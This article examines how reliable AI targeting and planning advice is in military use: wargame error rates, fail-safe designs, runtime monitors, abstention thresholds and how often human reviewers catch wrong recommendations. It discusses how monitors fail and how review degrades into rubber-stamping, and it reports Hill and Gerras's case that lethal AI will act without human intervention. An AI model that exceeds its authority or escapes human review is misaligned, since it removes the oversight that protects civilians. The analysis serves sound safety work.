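
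Major General Robert Claude, who was involved in the programme, was more reserved. He told reporters that AI tools had produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in 16 minutes, but that not all of the AI's plans were viable, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The two accounts are compatible, since humans make mistakes too. But if the error rate stays the same while the number of options rises thirtyfold, the number of wrong options also rises thirtyfold. Much then depends on the quality of the few options the software ranks highest, which an error rate for all 6,000 does not measure.

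In the same experiment, a single adjustment to one company's algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70 per cent to more than 90, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. That would have cut the failure rate by more than two-thirds. The improvement was estimated rather than measured, and gains of this size are typical of young software that still has large faults. Claude blamed the errors partly on the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in all the checks, and said that a system for real use would take longer.

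In the third experiment, in September 2025, 97 per cent of the courses of action from the best AI tools were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of those from people. People typically took about 19 minutes, and the machines were up to 90 per cent faster. The organisers observed no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output. These findings come from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own report.

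This is evidence that software can beat a human staff at a planning task, and a fair comparison has to count both failure rates. The size of the margin is less certain, because the 97 per cent is the score of the best tools and the 48 per cent is for human performance generally. The human score may also have been low because the plans drew on unfamiliar forces. After the previous experiment, one battle manager told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. The official account also omits the number of plans behind the percentages. If judges had examined 100 plans and rejected 3, the true failure rate could still be nearly 8 per cent.

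Weather matters more. The simulation could not fully include it, so organisers added effects such as closed airfields by hand. The one error Claude had described from the second experiment concerned weather, so the 97 per cent figure may leave out a kind of mistake the Air Force already knew about.

Later experiments have been more ambitious, but the published results are mostly about speed. One experiment in 2026 combined tools for three successive decisions. An air battle manager quoted in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* said his team could complete five or six tasks in the time one had taken. The article gives no error rate, which would be useful because errors accumulate across successive decisions. If each of three tools were right 97 per cent of the time, and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 91 per cent of the time.

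### Right once or right every time

A model that is right 97 per cent of the time may err at random on any case, or it may fail every time on the same few. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 general-purpose models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for both kinds of failure. The researchers wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each model answered every question six times. The researchers then estimated how often a model answers correctly on a single try, and how often it answers all four questions in a group correctly four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers.

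The five best models scored between 96 and 98 per cent on a single try, but averaged only 85.8 per cent when a question counted only if they answered it correctly all 16 times. The score of the leader, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, fell from 97.8 to 92.4 per cent. If its errors had been spread randomly across the questions, it would have scored only about 70 per cent over 16 tries. It did better because nearly all its errors fell on the same few questions. Asking it again therefore hardly helps. With four tries at each question, it found the right answer 97.9 per cent of the time, compared with 97.8 per cent with one.

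Testers need many different cases, along with small variations on each. Running 300 cases ten times each does not amount to 3,000 independent trials, and counting it that way would make the 3/n bound far too low.

A second model from another company may also be a weaker check than it seems. In one group of spatial-reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. Littlewood and Strigini described a similar pattern decades earlier, in experiments where separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Using several versions improved reliability, but by much less than if they had failed independently, partly because some inputs are hard for everybody and so act as a common cause of failure.

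About 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects. Extra reasoning did little to reduce these errors. It raised the consistency score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from 55 to 97.5 per cent on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 67 to 70 per cent on vision tasks. Extra reasoning is therefore a poor substitute for better images or a specialised detector when a staff uses such a model to interpret drone video.

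These numbers don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had already got wrong, and they did not test specialised systems like Maven. People also made mistakes, answering the first question of each group correctly 90.8 per cent of the time.

### Simple tools and questions about the enemy

Designers also have to trade reliability against performance, and armed forces have more reason than civilian users to choose performance. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civilian ones. Protection from the enemy depends largely on sophisticated technology, while protection from a system's own faults calls for simple, conservative designs. A tool that only checks whether an aircraft has enough fuel is easy to test thoroughly. A tool that also accounts for weather,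 air defences and the enemy's likely response is more useful to a commander, but testers can examine only a tiny share of the situations it might face.

The enemy's response is the hardest thing to predict. CSET distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human interactions, for which accurate models and directly observed data are lacking. Better engineering can improve forecasts of what an opposing commander will do, but it cannot remove all the uncertainty.

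This affects what can be concluded from the DASH results. A judge can check whether a plan has enough fuel and suitable weapons, and call it tactically valid, without knowing whether it would succeed against an enemy who reacts. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that, after an experiment in July 2026, the programme's director said future DASH experiments would present ambiguous situations with no perfect answer. That should make the experiments more realistic, but it will also make a figure like 97 per cent harder to define.

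A corps can therefore ask for different evidence for different parts of a recommendation. It can test the fuel calculations by running 3,000 of them in a few seconds and checking each against a known answer. But no test will give it a trustworthy failure rate for a plan that works only if the opposing commander retreats, because the corps cannot collect 3,000 comparable decisions by that commander.

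## What can the system fall back to when it fails in combat?

No amount of testing will reveal every failure rate, so designers also have to decide what the software should do when something goes wrong in combat. Engineers distinguish four designs.

| Design | What happens after a fault | In the corps's system |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-stop | The system halts, and users can tell that it has halted | The target list disappears and a notice gives the time of the last update |
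| Fail-safe | The system enters a state in which it does no harm | The software withholds nominations and closes its link to the artillery |
| Fail-operational | The essential function continues, usually on a spare | A second server takes over the target list |
| Graceful degradation | The system continues with fewer abilities | The software stops ranking targets but still shows drone video and known sites |

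*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) treats labels such as "fail-safe" and "fail-operational" as descriptions of how a system responds to a particular fault, so a label may not hold for the whole system. The corps's software might be fail-operational when one of its two servers burns out, but have no safe response to a wrong database entry, because both servers hold the same entry. A supplier who advertises a "fail-safe" product therefore needs to list the faults that the label covers.

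### When stopping is dangerous

Some machines have an obvious safe state. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a ground vehicle, which can stop. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in midair, so its designers may choose a circle that it can safely keep flying.

In combat, the safe state also depends on the mission and the moment. Suppose the software that merges radar tracks into an air-defence picture starts to show aircraft that are not there. The crew can shut it down and restart it on a quiet night, but doing so during a raid could lead to more deaths than a few false tracks would, because the crew would lose sight of the real missiles too. Putting Patriot air-defence launchers on standby involves the same trade-off, because it prevents them from hitting friendly aircraft but also from stopping missiles.

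Graceful degradation is often the better choice during the raid. The software could keep showing every track, mark the doubtful ones and stop recommending which to shoot. In *Software-Defined Defence*, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) expect monitoring during use to make this possible, but say methods proven in civilian industry still need testing against an adversary.

Degraded service also needs a computer that the unit can reach, and jamming can cut a unit off from the remote data centres where large models usually run. According to Defense One's *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running* (2026), the US Marine Corps plans to evaluate software that links radios, phones and drones into a local network, so that AI tools keep working without the cloud. It is unclear whether the Marines' earlier experiments ever cut the cloud connection. A local tool may also have less data,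 and the article mentions Anthropic's concern that language models may invent missing information. A degraded system should therefore show its users which sources it has lost.

A fail-operational design needs a backup that is ready before the fault, because preparing one afterwards can take many months. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred the use of Anthropic's model Claude after a six-month phase-out. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that Palantir would have to replace Claude in Maven and rebuild parts of the software. One contractor's chief executive said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

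*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that on 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of advanced-AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. That provides spare suppliers, but someone still has to connect a second model to Maven and test it there, and users have to learn its weaknesses. Scientific American points out that people will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the replacement makes new ones.

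### Noticing the failure

A fallback starts only after a person or a program notices that something is wrong. A confidence threshold blocks answers with a low confidence score. An out-of-distribution alarm gives a warning when new inputs look very different from familiar data. A data-age check tests whether each source is older than a set limit. Engineers can detect a loss of service with a "heartbeat", a regular signal whose absence shows that a component has stopped.

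At the depot, only the data-age check would have helped much. The model's 91 per cent confidence would have passed many thresholds, and six trucks in a yard would have resembled the military vehicles in its training data.

Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, studied alarms for small language models that choose from a fixed list of options. They found that an input's unfamiliarity was an unreliable guide to error, because the models could handle some unfamiliar inputs easily and gave wrong answers to some familiar-looking questions with high confidence. Another alarm counted how often each label appeared in a batch of 50 answers and compared the counts with the usual frequencies. When the mix of correct labels changed, this alarm detected 95 to 99 per cent of the changes that the other alarms missed.

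In the corps, this alarm might go off if the share of sites labelled as launchers suddenly tripled. It could not show whether the software had gone wrong or the enemy had brought up more launchers, so an analyst would have to check.

### Answering fewer cases

When a single case is in doubt, the software can abstain, meaning it withholds its answer and passes the case to a person. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes the result in terms of coverage, the share of cases the system answers, and risk, the error rate among those answers. Two systems' error rates are comparable only at the same coverage, because a supplier can usually lower the error rate by making the software answer fewer cases.

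In a hypothetical example, a system answers 1,000 cases and gets 30 wrong, an error rate of 3 per cent. Its designers then restrict it to the 800 cases in which it is most confident, and it gets 8 wrong, or 1 per cent. Staff handle the other 200 cases, which takes 50 hours at 15 minutes each.

The software would have got 22 of those 200 cases (11 per cent) wrong. Abstention reduces total errors only if the staff, who are getting the hard cases, do better than that. If they get 5 per cent wrong, they add 10 errors and the total falls from 30 to 18. These figures depend on how well the confidence signal picks out doubtful cases. If the software withheld 200 cases at random, its error rate would stay at about 3 per cent.

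Some confidence signals are much better than others at separating right answers from wrong ones. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared several on small models. When one model answered only the 80 per cent of science questions it was most confident about, its error rate was 36.9 per cent if the researchers measured confidence by average word probability, but 27.1 per cent if they had the model check its own answers. To keep its error rate to 10 per cent or less, the model could answer fewer than 1 question in 100 using word probability, but 46 in 100 using self-checking. On another test, self-checking had a much smaller advantage over average word probability, and a different probability score beat self-checking. Today's leading models make far fewer errors than these small ones, but a corps would still have to test a confidence signal on the kinds of cases it handles.

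Designers can also attach a statistical guarantee to the threshold. Saeed and colleagues start with a strict threshold and loosen it step by step, using cases with known answers. At each step they calculate, with 90 per cent confidence, an upper limit on the error rate among the cases the system answers, and stop when that limit reaches the target.

Like the 3/n bound, the guarantee holds only if later cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Under changed conditions, the error rate exceeded a 10 per cent target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, compared with 5 to 15 for a simpler confidence score. One change removed the correct option from the list, which made every answer wrong. A model has the same problem if it can label the depot as a launcher site, a barracks or a fuel store, but not as an aid depot.

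The right amount of abstention depends on what it costs to refer a case to a person. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers often trace the standard rule to a 1970 paper by Chow. If the person always gets the case right, the software should abstain when

probability of error × cost of an error > cost of a referral

Suppose an error does as much harm as losing 25 hours of staff time, and referring a case to staff takes 15 minutes of their time. The software should then abstain and refer the case whenever the chance of error is above 1 per cent. During an offensive, an hour of staff time may be worth five times as much. If the harm from an error has not also increased, the threshold rises to 5 per cent and the software should answer more of the doubtful cases itself.

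Kane and Chaudhry write that US Central Command used Maven to generate and rank roughly a thousand targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran. If withheld cases needed 50 hours of extra review in a day, they would occupy five analysts on 12-hour shifts. With only two analysts, more than half of those cases would still be waiting at the end of the day, and each case that nobody reviews in time is itself a failure.

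### A simple monitor around a complex system

Runtime assurance makes a separate, simpler program responsible for safety. A monitor checks what the complex component is about to do and, if that would break a safety rule, hands control to a simple backup that engineers have already verified. Engineers call this version the Simplex architecture. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that its purpose is to limit the learned component's authority without engineers having to verify that component completely.

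This is useful for software that changes often. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers do not have to verify the safety mechanism again when the complex component changes. The evidence about the monitor therefore still holds after an update to the image model.

The US Air Force has used this design since 2014 in the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), first on F-16 fighters. Here the complex component is the pilot. The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does not react, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up sharply and then returns control to the pilot. In May 2016 a student over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the F-16 dropped more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive while the instructor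 was still shouting over the radio.

Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* reports that Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic recoveries in testing without a failure. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate in similar conditions is below about 1 in 560. Shapiro also cites an Air Force forecast that the system would save 10 lives over the F-16's remaining service life. It had saved 11 pilots by July 2020, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives a later total of 13. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the first save came during a steep strafing attack.

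These counts depend on judgements about what would have happened without the system. For the F-22, the Air Force Safety Center counts three saves and Lockheed Martin only one, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet*. Even so, the F-16 record is strong evidence that a simple monitor can work under extreme pressure, including when the pilot is unconscious.

The system's designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and started a recovery when they felt they had to. The designers used the results to define when an automatic recovery would be a nuisance, and aimed for recoveries that begin less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late. Pilots can switch the system off, and one told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to do so.

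A monitor can fail together with the system it backs up. In May 2023 an F-16 lost part of its electrical power 11 seconds after takeoff from Osan, South Korea. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, Auto GCAS failed at that moment, and the main horizon display later gave false readings without any warning. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Electrical Issue, Poor Weather Led to Fiery F-16 Crash in S. Korea* (2024) adds that the standby display was also inaccurate. The pilot, in thick cloud, could not tell where the horizon was and ejected at 710 feet. A monitor that relied on the corps's old database would be vulnerable to the same kind of common-cause failure.

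### Hard limits for advice

Auto GCAS has an easier job than a monitor for military advice would have. It prevents collisions with the ground, which can be defined exactly, and pulling up is almost always better than hitting the ground. Its terrain map also stays accurate for years. A monitor for military advice would have no instrument to measure whether a building is the right target, and withholding a nomination can be worse than issuing it. A target's status can also change quickly, as the depot's did last week.

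The nearest equivalents are hard limits that a simple program can check. A no-strike rule might block any nomination within 200 metres of a site on the no-strike list. A data-expiry rule might block any nomination that relies on a copy of that list more than a week old. Both rules use only coordinates and dates, so engineers can test them thoroughly. The corps needs both, because the no-strike rule alone, working from an old copy of the list, would have allowed the depot's nomination.

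These checks also have to come early enough for a monitor to act while the backup can still work. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed but can no longer avoid crashing. For a strike, this means checking the latest no-strike list again shortly before the last moment at which someone can cancel. A check at nomination would miss any site that a liaison officer added afterwards.

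Hard limits can also do harm. If jamming stops updates for eight days, a one-week expiry rule blocks every nomination, even of launchers firing at the corps's own troops. Designers could make an exception for launchers that a drone can see firing, or let the software display expired nominations without sending fire orders. Auto GCAS has a setting with smaller safety margins for low flying, and a commander could similarly choose the expiry limit before an operation. If the limit blocks too many good nominations, staff will probably find a way around it.

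A no-strike rule protects only listed sites, so a clinic missing from the list gets no protection. A target nomination that passes every check may still be for an empty field. Hard limits can therefore prevent some of the worst errors, but they cannot guard against bad advice in general the way Auto GCAS guards F-16s against flying into the ground.

### Going back to manual work

If the software produces nothing usable, the staff must do the work themselves. Air Force Times reported that some Pentagon employees had to go back to searching large datasets with tools such as Excel during the Claude phase-out. A corps in battle would have less time and probably too few people. If its staff has shrunk as much as Maven's, from 2,000 to 20, those who remain can do about 1 per cent of the work by hand, or 10 nominations a week instead of 1,000. The corps is unlikely to keep 2,000 people in reserve,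 but it can decide in advance which 10 nominations matter most.

Those 20 people must also know how to find vehicles in raw drone video, how to estimate civilian casualties and whom to call about a protected site. People get worse at such tasks when they stop doing them, and newcomers never learn them if the software handles all the routine cases. If a third of the staff leaves each year and the replacements have only ever used the software, after three years just 30 per cent of the staff will have ever worked without it. The loss is easy to overlook because nobody needs the old skills while the software works.

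Regular practice without the system prepares staff to work when it fails. In *Military must train to fight when communications break down* (Losey, 2023), Andrew Metrick of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, says forces should assume their communications will fail in places. A corps could switch off its software for a day during an exercise and count how many target nominations the staff complete and how many are wrong. This would also show whether the staff have what they need, such as a recent local copy of the no-strike list and a record of what the software was working on when it stopped.

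Analysts also get some practice when the system abstains. The 200 cases sent to staff in the worked example take 50 hours, but they give analysts a reason to keep using their own judgement. Because analysts still have the software's maps and databases when they work on these cases, they also need exercises without them.

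## How often does a human reviewer catch a wrong recommendation?

Some wrong recommendations will reach the staff because the software fails to detect a problem with them, and only a person can then stop them. How often people catch them varies widely. In the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues on uncrewed vehicles, people with a detailed display rejected roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of wrong recommendations. No armed force appears to have published such a figure for staff reviewing real targets, so any estimate for combat has to start from experiments on students, volunteers and doctors.

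### What a working override needs

A system with a reject button formally has an override, but to stop the strike on the depot, the corps's analyst also needs the authority to press it, time to look at the evidence, and enough skill to tell an aid truck from a launcher in poor video. If only the commander can reject a nomination, the analyst has to pass doubts up the chain while the artillery waits.

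Independent information is easier to overlook. Somebody has to ask a source that does not draw on the software's records, such as the liaison officer who put the depot on the no-strike list, to avoid a common-cause failure. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a bill, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, that would require commanders to verify certain AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. That would help only if the source were also independent. Otherwise, a commander could check the target against the corps's old site database, which contains no AI but still lists the depot as a launcher site.

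Finally, the reviewer must be able to reject a recommendation without being penalized. This is hard to arrange because most objections to a fairly reliable system turn out to be mistaken.

### Fourteen minutes for each target

Kane and Chaudhry report roughly 1,000 targets for the first day of the 2026 campaign against Iran. If a staff of 20 reviewers, each working 12 hours, had to review that many targets in 24 hours, they would have 240 hours in total, or 14.4 minutes per target.

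The real figure would be lower. If meals, handovers and briefings take three hours of each shift, 10.8 minutes remain per target. If every target needs two of the 20 reviewers, such as an analyst and a lawyer, each reviewer has 5.4 minutes per target. Targets also arrive unevenly. If half the day's targets arrive in a six-hour rush, ten reviewers are on duty and each target needs only one of them, a reviewer has 7.2 minutes per target, even if nobody takes a break. An analyst can look at the images and read the file in five or seven minutes, but probably cannot reach a liaison officer and wait for an answer.

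The staff could save time by sorting the targets. If reviewers spent only two minutes on each of 800 routine targets, they would have over an hour for each of the other 200. But they would have to know which 200 to pick. The depot had a 91 per cent confidence figure and a low estimate of civilian casualties, so they would have classed it as routine.

Reviewers can keep up with a large number of recommendations by checking each one less carefully. Hill and Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, quote a user of Israel's Lavender system who recalled spending 20 seconds on each target. At that pace, one person could approve 1,000 targets in under six hours.

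### Why reviewers learn to say yes

Now suppose 2 per cent of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the reviewers reject 70 per cent of the wrong ones and 10 per cent of the right ones.

| | Wrong recommendations | Right recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 14 | 98 |
| Approved | 6 | 882 |

The reviewers stop 14 errors, which is a useful result, but they also stop 98 sound recommendations. Only one rejection in eight is justified.

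Each reviewer handles 50 recommendations in a shift and meets one error on average, though more than a third of shifts will contain none. Over a few weeks, a reviewer who objects when in doubt will repeatedly hear that the software was right. Reviewers are also more likely to learn of a wrong rejection than a wrong approval. A real launcher that a reviewer rejects may fire that evening, and everyone will know, but a strike on the wrong building may never be recognized as a mistake because nobody from the corps visits the site.

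A commander who judges reviewers by how often they are right will reward those who approve everything. Such a reviewer would be right 98 per cent of the time, because 980 of the 1,000 recommendations are sound. The reviewers in the table are right 896 times in 1,000, or about 90 per cent. To reach 98 per cent while catching the same 14 errors, they could wrongly reject no more than 14 of the 980 sound recommendations, or 1.4 per cent.

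It is better to judge a reviewer's objections by the harm they prevent. A commander who thinks one wrong strike is worse than losing seven good targets has to accept up to seven mistaken objections for each correct one, and tell the staff so in advance.

Human reviewers can also cause deaths by rejecting correct output. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes rejected a correct identification from the ship's own combat system before shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

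### Cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues ran the closest available test of military reviewers. They compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile, based on the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

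In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to answer the question, cadets switched to the AI's answer in 8.3 per cent of the trials in which it was wrong, and the public did so in 18.2 per cent. These figures are adjusted for differences in age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and experience with it. Both estimates are quite uncertain, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public.

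The measure counts only people who changed their answer, so it does not show that cadets catch 92 per cent of errors. A cadet who misidentified the aircraft unaided, and then saw the AI agree, also let the error through. This must have happened fairly often, since cadets got only 77 per cent of the untimed practice pictures right. The public got 52 per cent right, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to take advice.

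Staying vigilant was easier in the experiment than it would be in a war, for two reasons. About half of the advice was wrong, so the cadets had many chances to notice that the adviser made mistakes, whereas a reviewer in the example above sees one error per shift. The cadets also had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, while an analyst at the corps sees the label "rocket-launcher site" straight away. On the other hand, real reviewers have minutes instead of seconds and know that lives depend on them, whereas the cadets were volunteers earning a bonus of 0.1 per cent of their course points.

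Cadets switched more often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 per cent of cases) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6 per cent). Among the public, the rates were nearly the same (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). It is sensible to give more weight to a well-tested adviser, but doing so makes the cadets dependent on accurate labels. In this experiment, the adviser labelled "extensively tested" was right no more often than the other.

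Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education explains the cadets' advantage, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. West Point selects its students, and the researchers surveyed the cadets in 2025 but the public in 2022. When they analysed both groups together, people with more AI background were not significantly less likely to follow wrong advice.

The design comes from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024), which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. The people who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If training changes people in the same way, a one-day introduction to AI could make a staff trust its advice more. That is a guess, because the study compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone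 through a course.

### Experts at their own work

Medical experiments that test experts on familiar work are closer to the situation of an experienced targeting analyst than the study of cadets, who were learning a game. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They first worked unaided, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with estimates from a working AI model. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

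The researchers counted how often experts moved from the correct side of a 25 per cent threshold, which matters for genetic testing, to the wrong side after seeing wrong advice. This happened in 38 of 560 cases, or about 7 per cent. Right advice corrected a wrong judgement in 29 cases. The AI therefore caused more wrong threshold decisions than it corrected, even though it made the experts' estimates more accurate on average.

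Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 cases each. In those cases, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but with so few cases that difference could be chance. There is better evidence that experts relied more on the AI when hurried. They moved 54 per cent of the way towards its estimate, compared with 48 per cent when they had no time limit.

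The 7 per cent figure is not a miss rate, because the 560 cases include many in which the AI was right. Some of the 38 reversals may also have been unrelated to the AI. Pathologists often disagree about such estimates, and an expert who repeated the task unaided might have changed a few answers. The study had no second unaided round to show how many.

More experienced experts relied less on the AI, which is encouraging for a military staff. But experts felt more confident with the AI's help, and those who felt most confident with it also relied on it most. A reviewer's confidence in an approved target is therefore poor evidence that anyone checked it properly.

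Other research also suggests that experts resist bad advice better on realistic tasks. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the outcome and an incentive to finish quickly, or gave experts a task unlike their normal work. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks resembling their own jobs, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. The comparison covers few studies, which differed in many other ways, so it is suggestive at best.

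Ziadeh and Knoche also identify conditions that make even capable people rely more on AI. Searching through images is tiring and can lead people to look only at what the AI has highlighted. People also rely on AI more for predictions than for judgements about the present, and more when the evidence conflicts. Staff who are reviewing drone video for the tenth hour, or forecasting what an enemy brigade will do next, face several of these conditions at once. Expertise probably helps most when the question is clear and the reviewer is early in the shift.

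Even a careful reviewer can make the result worse. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone covered 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses occurred in decision-making tasks. Combinations did well when people were better than the AI at the task, and badly when the AI was better.

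The best planning tools now outscore human staff in Air Force trials, which is a serious problem for the idea that a person always adds safety. These scores aren't decisive, though, because average accuracy usually counts all errors equally. A strike on an aid depot is much worse than a missed launcher, so a reviewer who lowers accuracy may still reduce harm. A reviewer who can telephone the liaison officer can also get information the software lacks. Reviewers who see only the software's screen are in a much weaker position to catch its mistakes.

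### Remedies and the time they take

The most direct remedy is to make people judge a case before they see the AI's answer. Ziadeh and Knoche conclude that this can lead to more appropriate use of AI and more accurate decisions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several such designs on 199 people in 2021 and found that the designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did. Participants rated the most effective designs lowest. A corps cannot hide all of the AI's output, because the analyst has to know where to look, but the software could show the images and coordinates first and withhold the label, ranking and confidence figure until the analyst has recorded a view.

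Another remedy is to seed the queue with known errors, as airport security does by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Seeding makes errors less rare and gives reviewers prompt feedback. It also lets the commander measure the catch rate. If reviewers reject 35 of 50 planted errors, the true rate for errors of that kind is probably between 57 and 83 per cent. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and the software must ensure that none can reach the guns, which is especially important if the system sends fire orders automatically after approval.

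Training can include failures of the automated system. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with the help of an automated adviser. Those who had seen the adviser fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. The sample was very small, but the method takes few resources and a military staff can use it in peacetime.

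Evidence is mixed on whether showing uncertainty and explanations helps reviewers. Ziadeh and Knoche report that explanations made people more confident in some studies and more doubtful in others, and sometimes only added to their workload. Simple categories seem to help people spot wrong recommendations, so a red label reading "no-strike list out of date" may work better than a date in a corner of the screen.

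None of this is free. The hours below are invented, but they show the scale of the problem for 20 reviewers and 1,000 targets.

| Remedy | Assumption | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the answer | 3 extra minutes per target | 50 hours |
| Seeded errors | 50 extra targets at 14.4 minutes | 12 hours |
| Displayed uncertainty | 30 seconds of extra reading per target | 8 hours |
| Training with failures | 4 hours per reviewer, before the operation | 80 hours |

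The three remedies used during the battle would take 70 of the 240 hours, leaving about ten minutes of ordinary review per target. In a rush, the staff could apply the first remedy only to the most dangerous strikes, but they would then face the difficulty, described earlier, of identifying those strikes.

### Does approval amount to control?

Many people see human judgement as the essential safeguard. Aerospace America's *Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Warfare* urges Congress to require human oversight of any decision involving lethal force and to leave the final say with responsible human operators. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks at the United Nations, applies the concern to advice as well as weapons, since AI now helps decide whom to target and how to weigh the expected harm to civilians. Part of the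 case for human oversight would hold even if reviewers caught few wrong recommendations, because a court can hold an officer, but not a program, responsible for approving an unlawful strike.

Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, was confident that there was a human in the loop during strikes, according to the NOTUS article *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. He may well be right, but "in the loop" also describes a person who approves a target after 20 seconds, so having a human there does not guarantee a careful review.

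Witnesses also warned Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, among others, and names the erosion of meaningful human control as one of the concerns behind the hearing. People who demand human control therefore often agree with people who doubt that approval provides it, as both want approval to involve more than clicking a button.

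Hill and Gerras share the doubt but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that in high-intensity war, staff will be unable to slow the flow of decisions and will clear the backlog by approving recommendations in bundles, deferring to the AI, or changing its settings without permission, for example to let it handle more cases alone. Bundling can quickly weaken human control. A commander who spends 15 minutes on a package of 25 targets has 36 seconds for each, and if 2 per cent of targets are wrong, about 40 per cent of such packages contain at least one error. Hill and Gerras think that AI systems which make lethal decisions without human intervention are probably inevitable. They add that a system designed to weigh risks to people might choose more compassionately than a person using an AI adviser.

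This account of the backlog is plausible, but it rests on general psychology, soldiers' recollections and an analogy with a television comedy, and includes no measured catch rates. It also fits urgent decisions, such as how to respond to incoming missiles, better than decisions that can wait, such as whether to strike a depot. Removing the reviewers would clear the queue but let every wrong nomination through. In the example above, that means 20 wrong targets instead of 6.

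*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group ARI, goes further, claiming that supervision of autonomous systems "collapses under realistic operational conditions" and turns into rubber-stamping. The experiments do not support a claim that strong. The pathologists accepted harmful advice no more often with a countdown running than without one. However, they faced the countdown for only ten images at a time, and nobody has tested this over a 12-hour shift.

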